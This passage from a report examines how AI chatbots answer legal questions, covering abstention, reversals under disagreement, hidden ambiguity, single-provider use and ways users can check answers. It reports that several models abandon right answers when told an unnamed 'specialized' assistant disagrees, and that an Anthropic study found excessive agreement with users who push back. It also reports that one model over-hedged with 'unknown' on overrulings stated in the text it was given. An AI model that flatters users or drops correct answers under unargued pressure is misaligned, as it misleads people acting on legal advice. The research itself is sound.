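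*A "decision model", which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text.

Models from different providers varied widely in how often they picked a holding when none was right. Claude Haiku 5.5 was more than twice as likely to do so as Gemini 3.8 Flash. Demir tested mostly small, cheap models and ran them with little or no reasoning, so the ranking may not hold for the same companies' best models. In the one example Demir prints in full, all six text-generating models picked the same wrong holding.

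Jev made the fewest wrong picks, but it also rejected the right holding about a quarter of the time. Demir argues that this can be a good trade, because a wrong citation may end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary abstention costs a lawyer one more search. Suppose again that a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as an abstention. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right should then commit only if

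(1 − *p*) × *k* < 1, or *p* > 1 − 1/*k*

If a wrong citation is five times as bad as an extra search, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. If it is ten times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Demir knows of no estimate of the real ratio, which is presumably higher for a filing in court than for a first look at a problem.

This rule works only if a model tends to be more confident when its answer is more likely to be right. In a pilot with 1,000 passages, GPT-6 Luna gave a confidence score with each answer. When none of the holdings was right but it picked one anyway, its confidence averaged 91%. Yet treating every answer below 90% as an abstention substantially reduced its wrong picks. The scores were far too high as probabilities but still helped to separate better answers from worse ones. A user would need questions with known answers to find the right cut-off,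 and contested questions don't have known answers.

Demir's test also has a correct answer for every passage, even if that answer is "none". For a lawyer, finding no suitable precedent is a different problem from finding two that conflict. A model could learn to recognize when a holding is missing and still present one side of a circuit split as settled law.

### When another expert disagrees

A model may abandon a firm answer as soon as someone disagrees. In *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, Tang and Lin (2026) asked models yes-or-no questions in medicine, science and law. For the legal questions, the model had to decide whether an excerpt from a contract supported a statement about it. Tang and Lin then told the model that another AI assistant, "specialized" in the field, had given the opposite answer. In the main test, the other assistant gave no reasons.

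The next table covers only the legal questions. The rates at which models abandoned right answers and corrected wrong ones are calculated from the published accuracy and reversal figures.

| Measure | Five older models | Four newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 85.9% | 88.5% |
| Correct after the disagreement | 77.0% | 83.7% |
| Answers reversed | 18.7% | 9.4% |
| Share of right answers abandoned | 16% | 8% |
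| Share of wrong answers corrected | 35% | 20% |

Both groups were more than twice as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, and both still became less accurate, because they had far more right answers to lose. If a share *a* of the first answers is right, and a model abandons a share *h* of those and corrects a share *b* of the rest, its accuracy changes by

(1 − *a*) × *b* − *a* × *h*

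Reversing answers raises accuracy only if the ratio of the reversal rate for wrong answers to the rate for right ones exceeds the ratio of right to wrong first answers. With 88.5% of first answers right, the newer models needed to be 7.7 times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one, but they were only about 2.5 times as likely. The newer models answered fewer questions and were given different prompts, so their lower reversal rate doesn't prove that models have improved.

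For the newer models, Tang and Lin report individual results only across all three fields. About 40% of those models' questions were legal.

| Model | Reversed when asked to reconsider | Reversed when an unnamed assistant disagreed | Reversed when a "specialized" assistant disagreed | Change in accuracy after the "specialized" disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.6% | 6.8% | 13.6% | −8.8 points |
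| Grok 4.5 | 1.6% | 5.2% | 8.0% | −4.8 points |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3.1% | 2.7% | 5.3% | −2.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8% | 3.6% | 2.8% | +0.4 points |

Claude Opus 4.8 reversed its answer no more often under expert disagreement than when asked to think again, so ordinary instability could account for all its reversals. GPT-5.6 Terra reversed twice as often when the other assistant had the "specialized" label. Adding that the other assistant "may be wrong" lowered Terra's reversal rate from 13.6% to 9.2%. A lawyer could therefore get a different answer from some models by mentioning that a specialist colleague disagrees, without giving any argument.

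The researchers had removed every question that the contract did not settle, so the loss of accuracy doesn't apply to contested law. On contested questions, an expert's disagreement is usually a good reason to become less sure. A model limited to yes or no can't express that doubt. It can only keep its answer or switch, and a switch may sound just as confident as the first answer. Repeating the test on contested questions, with a confidence score before and after the disagreement, would show whether models respond more sensibly when they can report being less sure.

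### One reading in place of several

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call it "ambiguity collapse" when a model picks one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the debate through which people normally settle the meaning. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" used ChatGPT to screen for them. The Bible has passages that arguably qualify, but someone who sees only a yes or no can't tell that it is a borderline case.

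People also settle on one reading of ambiguous language, and judges do so as part of their job. Gur-Arieh and colleagues argue that models differ from people in three ways. One model may give millions of users the same reading of a term. Users may treat its polished answer as final, whereas they would weigh a colleague's opinion against their own. A court's interpretation also comes with an author, reasons and usually a route of appeal, which a chatbot's answer mostly lacks.

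They describe resulting harms to both users and society. Users lose the chance to work through alternative readings, and may not learn that any exist or that choosing between them took a value judgment. Society may lose those readings altogether if one model's interpretation spreads into documents and other tools and becomes the default. Courts can limit this by deciding a case on narrow grounds or declining to hear a dispute that isn't ready for decision.

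Gur-Arieh and colleagues support these arguments with examples but don't measure how often the harms occur. Some of the examples don't involve language models. The US tax agency's Interactive Tax Assistant, an older kind of automated tool, asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". Someone may rely on the result and learn later that courts disagree. The same could happen to someone who phoned a hurried accountant, so the harm depends partly on what people would otherwise have used.

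Hedging every answer also makes models less useful. A survey of competing theories of habitability won't help a tenant who needs to know what to do about a broken heater this week. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times about overrulings that the Supreme Court had announced in the text the model was given. Users also learn to skip warnings that appear on every answer.

A warning is informative only if it appears more often on contested questions than on settled ones. Suppose a fifth of the legal questions that people ask are contested. If a model warns that the law is unsettled on 80% of those and on 10% of the others, then a question that draws a warning has a two-in-three chance of being contested:

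(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.67

If it gives the warning on 90% of both kinds, the chance stays at one in five, so the user learns nothing from the warning. None of these experiments measured both rates for the same models on real legal questions. The legal-philosophy results suggest that the rates would differ in the right direction, but they don't show by how much.

Instead of collapsing or abstaining, a model can recommend one reading, mention the main alternative, and explain what would decide between them, though most of these experiments left little room for this. Gur-Arieh and colleagues similarly write that a user may need "a brief map of the gray zone". For the bettor in Austin, such an answer might take two sentences, one on the state ban and one on the unsettled argument that federal law overrides it. The bettor could still ask for the odds, but would know that placing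 the bet carries a legal risk.

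## What a user who asks only one provider can miss

An answer that mentions the main alternative is most useful to someone who will never ask a second chatbot, and many people won't. *Consumer use and attitudes towards AI search tools* reports on a survey of 4,189 UK adults that the consumer organisation Which? commissioned in September 2025. Among people who searched with ChatGPT, 37% used no other AI search tool. For Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI, about a tenth of each tool's users relied on it alone. Based on the published numbers, about 45% of people who search with AI seem to use a single tool.

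Few users chose their chatbot for the quality of its answers. The most common reason for choosing any of the tools was that it was free. Nearly half of ChatGPT's users also said they chose it because it was well known, and 27% of Gemini's said they chose it because it was the default in an app they already used. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* finds that people encounter AI mainly through one chatbot, which makes them less likely to compare it with others.

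In the United States, 44% of adults use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot and 6% Claude, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026). The average chatbot user therefore uses about two. But someone who writes emails with Copilot and asks ChatGPT about an eviction hasn't compared the two chatbots' legal answers. Among people in the UK survey who searched with AI, only 23% often or always checked one AI tool against another.

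### How many people ask, and how many check

Estimates of how many people ask chatbots about the law vary widely. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 21% of American adults had done so in the week before a May poll. That seems high, because *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that only about half of adults use chatbots, so about two in five users would have to have asked a legal question that week. The May poll ran online, which may have over-represented heavy users, and "a legal question" could mean anything from a parking fine to a custody dispute.

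*What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, from the British legal charity JUSTICE, gives a narrower figure that is easier to interpret. JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab surveyed 3,287 people around the start of 2026. Of the 1,428 who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, 233 (16.3%) had used a chatbot for help with it.

Only 6% of those 233 relied on the chatbot alone. On average they used 3.7 sources, such as relatives, search engines and government websites, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. People with a live dispute evidently look further than the general surveys suggest. But some of those sources may be less independent than they appear. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten American adults read the AI summaries above search results, so someone who checks Gemini's answer on Google may be reading another answer from the same company's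 models.

In the May poll, 15% of adults said they always check a chatbot's answers against another source, and 18% said they mostly do. These appear to be shares of all adults, a third of whom have never used a chatbot, so the share of users who check consistently would be closer to half, not fewer than a third as Washington AI Network concludes. Even so, about one adult in four had acted on an unchecked answer in the previous week, as had 58% of people who use AI several times a day.

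### What a single answer hides

Someone who asks only one provider can't see what another provider's model would have concluded. The starkest example so far is the contract experiment, in which GPT-5 always recommended breach and Claude Opus 4.1 almost never did. Users' instructions can widen or narrow such gaps without the users realising it. JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) quotes a user who told a chatbot to "Act as a senior UK family law solicitor and strategic divorce advisor." A similar instruction in the contract experiment pushed Claude towards breach and Gemini away from it.

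The answer also doesn't show what the same model would have produced on another run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme write that most lawyers, judges and clerks who use these tools assume that the same input always produces the same output, as with most computer programs. They compare the models to James Shull, a judge whom the Virginia Supreme Court permanently removed from office after he settled a difficult custody case by tossing a coin. The comparison is a little harsh, because the arguments at least influenced the models' answers. But Shull knew he was relying on chance, and a chatbot's user may not, because the user sees only a reasoned opinion.

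Ordinary chatbots show some of this inconsistency too. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. It analysed 22 questions in detail, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support. Many of the answers were reliable, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent.

The most serious thing a user can miss is that lawyers disagree, since someone who doesn't know this has no reason to ask again. Full Fact found a related problem on settled questions, where several chatbots gave a rule from one part of the United Kingdom as if it applied in all four nations. For *AI in Legal Services*, Keating and Gosling (2026) interviewed experts in law and technology who feared that chatbots may not prompt people to seek professional advice when they need it.

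### What a second opinion adds

The 500 split appeals give a rough idea of how often asking a second model would reveal a dispute. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 gave different answers 20.75% of the time. A user who asked both would have seen no disagreement in nearly four out of five cases, although every case had divided a court. The models are old, so the exact percentages matter less than the method.

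Adding Gemini 1.5 helps, and the published rates for each pair are enough to calculate by how much. With only two possible answers, three models either all agree or split two to one. A two-to-one split always produces exactly two disagreeing pairs, because the odd one out disagrees with each of the others. Adding the three pairwise rates therefore counts every split twice:

chance of any disagreement = (20.75% + 28.28% + 29.99%) / 2 = 39.5%

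Even three providers' models would have agreed on about 60% of these disputed appeals.

Asking the same model twice is a useful comparison. The first three figures below are estimates that assume the same even spread as before, so that two runs on an unstable question differ a third of the time.

| Who the user asks | Chance of seeing two different answers |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5, twice | about 4% |
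| GPT-4o, twice | about 14% |
| Gemini 1.5, twice | about 17% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 | 20.75% |
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 28.28% |
| Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 | 29.99% |
| All three | 39.5% |

The estimates for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 are probably somewhat too high, because both models had many near-stable questions. Still, a GPT-4o user could have got a good part of the benefit of consulting Claude by asking GPT-4o again. Users of steadier models have more need of a second provider to discover a dispute. A Claude 3.5 user, for example, would have learned little by repeating the question and much more by asking another provider's model.

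How much a disagreement reveals depends on how often models also disagree about settled law. Suppose that a fifth of the questions people ask are contested, and that two models disagree on 20.75% of those and on 5% of the rest. When they disagree, the chance that the question is contested rises from 20% to 51%:

(0.2 × 0.2075) / (0.2 × 0.2075 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.51

When they agree, it falls only to 17%:

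(0.2 × 0.7925) / (0.2 × 0.7925 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 0.17

The 5% is invented, and a higher figure would make disagreement less informative. But as long as models usually agree on both kinds of question, their disagreement is still a useful warning, while their agreement is poor evidence that the law is settled.

When models disagree, lawyers may be divided on the question, or one model may have missed a recent ruling or misread a clause. Either way, the user has a reason to look further before acting.

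### Why a majority vote doesn't settle it

Someone with three answers may be tempted to follow the majority. For questions with a right answer, this can work well. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than any one of them:

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Taking the majority answer from several models is no more accurate than asking one if the models always make the same mistakes. The same is true if each model is right only half the time, because the majority is then right half the time too.

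A contested question has no agreed answer by which to judge the majority of models right. A two-to-one vote on an appeal panel decides the case because the law gives judges' votes that effect, but it gives no such effect to the answers of three models.

The models' votes were also a poor guide to the court's decision, even when all three agreed. When two models disagree about who should win, exactly one of them matches the court. From their individual match rates and the rate at which they disagreed, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 must therefore both have matched it in (52.89% + 46.44% − 29.99%) / 2, or 34.7%, of appeals. Similar arithmetic shows that GPT-4o was the only one to disagree in 9.5% of appeals, so all three matched the court in between 25% and 35%. They were unanimous in 60.5%, which means their unanimous answers were right about the court's decision only 42% to 57% of the time. With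 500 cases, these limits could move by a few points, but three matching answers still should not have reassured a user.

Shared errors weaken voting even where a right answer exists. On Arbel and Hoffman's contracts with a hidden clause, the models were wrong 13% of the time and the average correlation between their errors was 0.54. If two models err equally often, the chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong is

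0.13 + 0.54 × 0.87 = 0.60

If the models' errors were independent, the figure would be 13%. The contract questions had four options, so two models that were both wrong would sometimes choose different answers, showing the user that at least one was wrong. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong models must give the same answer, so comparing them doesn't expose the error.

Which? found a shared legal error when it put 40 consumer questions to six AI tools in September 2025. Asked about slow broadband, ChatGPT, Meta AI and Google's AI Overviews all missed that only some broadband companies have signed the regulator's voluntary code on guaranteed speeds, which lets their customers leave without a penalty if the speed falls short. Meta AI and AI Overviews also suggested that customers could leave any contract without a penalty. Anyone who checked one of those two tools against the other would have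 become more confident in bad advice.

Voting also discards the most useful part of a two-to-one split, which is the third model's reason for disagreeing. The user should want to know that reason, just as a lawyer reads a dissent. Software that merges several models' replies into one answer could hide the disagreement from everyone.

### Five ways to check an answer

The available checks catch different faults and differ considerably in what they require of the user. No published experiment appears to have compared them among people with real legal problems.

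| Check | What it can catch | Cost | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the best case on each side | An argument that the first answer left out | One more message | Anyone |
| Asking again with the parties reversed | An answer that depends on who is asking or who comes first | A new conversation and some rewriting | Anyone who can describe the other side's position fairly |
| Asking a second provider | A different conclusion, or one model's own mistake | A few minutes, often no money | Anyone willing to share the details with another company |
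| Reading the statute or ruling | Invented, outdated or misquoted law | Often free, but slow | People who can find and understand it |
| Consulting a lawyer | Missing facts, deadlines and local practice | Usually the most expensive | People who can pay or who qualify for free help |

Asking a model for both sides is probably the best place to start, because it raises the dispute directly instead of relying on two models happening to disagree. Models can do this, as the advocates in Suttle and Lillis's test did. But a model will also write a plausible case for a hopeless position, so the user should ask whether any court has accepted each argument, and then look up the rulings the model cites.

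Reversing the parties helps because a chatbot normally gets only one side's account. A tenant who has asked about a withheld deposit could open a new conversation and describe the same facts from the landlord's side. If each answer favors the person asking, the tenant has learned that the first answer depended partly on how they told the story. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) gives one-sided accounts as a reason Claude has difficulty staying neutral. Across about 38,000 conversations in which people wanted advice on what to do, an automated grader found excessive agreement with the user in 18% of those where the user pushed back, compared with 9% of the others. The grader was a Claude model, and the conversations covered far more than law.

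Using a new conversation for the second version of the story matters because some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5, change their answers much more readily when a counter-argument arrives as a reply. It also helps to turn off any memory feature, which could carry the first version into the second. A tenant still can't supply evidence that only the landlord has, so this check is a better test of the model's even-handedness than of the tenant's case.

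Of the three chatbot checks, only asking a second provider can reveal a leaning built into the first company's model. This would have helped a great deal on the question about breaking a contract, but hardly at all on the one about a landlord's notice, where nearly every model agreed. The consumer group Which? advises people to try two or three tools, since most are free. For a divorce or an immigration problem, the main drawback may be giving the same sensitive facts to another company.

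Reading the source is the best protection against law that doesn't exist. It would have exposed the seven-day "cure period" that Perplexity invented for Indian contract law. However, AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), based on a poll of about a thousand American adults, found that only 20% think it is easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. A link also doesn't guarantee that the answer matches the source. On one travel question, Copilot listed Which? as a source but gave different advice.

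Sources are less helpful on contested law, because a statute doesn't show that judges disagree about it. The bettor in Austin could read the Texas Penal Code correctly and conclude that the matter is simple. To find the dispute, the bettor would also need to read recent court rulings and know that federal law might matter.

Seeing a lawyer is the hardest recommendation to follow, since cost is often why people turned to a chatbot. According to the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, about 32% of adults in England and Wales with a legal problem get no professional help. In the JUSTICE survey, 33.9% of people who used a chatbot for a dispute had also seen a solicitor, compared with 44.6% of those who hadn't used one. The survey can't show whether chatbots replaced solicitors or whether people who couldn't afford a solicitor turned to chatbots.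 Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have contacted Citizens Advice or a legal helpline, which cost little or nothing.

A lawyer can ask for facts the client didn't think to mention, knows the local court, and has to answer for the advice. These are stronger reasons to pay for one than accuracy, because lawyers are not more accurate at everything (the models easily beat them on Arbel and Hoffman's hidden clauses) and two lawyers may disagree on a contested question. Some people in the JUSTICE study also used a chatbot to question their own lawyer's work, and one learned that a solicitor had verified a building's height on Google Maps.

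### What providers and regulators advise

Providers mostly tell users to verify answers. In replies to Which?, Google said its Gemini app reminds users to double-check information and recommends qualified professionals on legal, medical and financial matters. Microsoft said it encourages people to verify what any AI system produces. OpenAI recommended ChatGPT's search tool for researching consumer products, because it links to its sources. Anthropic says Claude acknowledges its limits on high-stakes questions and recommends human guidance. But Anthropic also says some users had turned to AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional.

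Users don't always see these reminders. When Which? asked about a builder who had done a bad job, Gemini failed to suggest getting legal advice before making a small claim. It also recommended withholding payment, which could put the customer in breach of contract. A general reminder is also weak on contested questions, because a user who checks a citation and finds it genuine may conclude that the answer is safe.

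Professional guidance has concentrated on lawyers. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme note that the American Bar Association has pointed its readers to the leading models for legal work, including writing briefs. A client can hold a lawyer who uses these models responsible for the result. The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, warns that someone who gets help directly from an AI tool may have no professional oversight or established way to complain. It found almost no standards written for legal AI tools aimed at the public. Of the more general standards that might apply, 58% are unenforceable guidance, and protection is especially weak on directing people to specialist help.

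In the Board's research, Keating and Gosling also asked the public what protections they would insist on. They identified five: a minimum guarantee of accuracy, no important action without consent, some human oversight, compensation for harm, and protection of personal data. The accuracy guarantee would cover the broadband error, because the code's terms are a matter of fact. It is hard to apply to questions on which courts disagree, because a defensible answer can still leave the user badly informed. A duty to say when the law is disputed would fit those questions better, and a regulator could enforce it without deciding which side is right.
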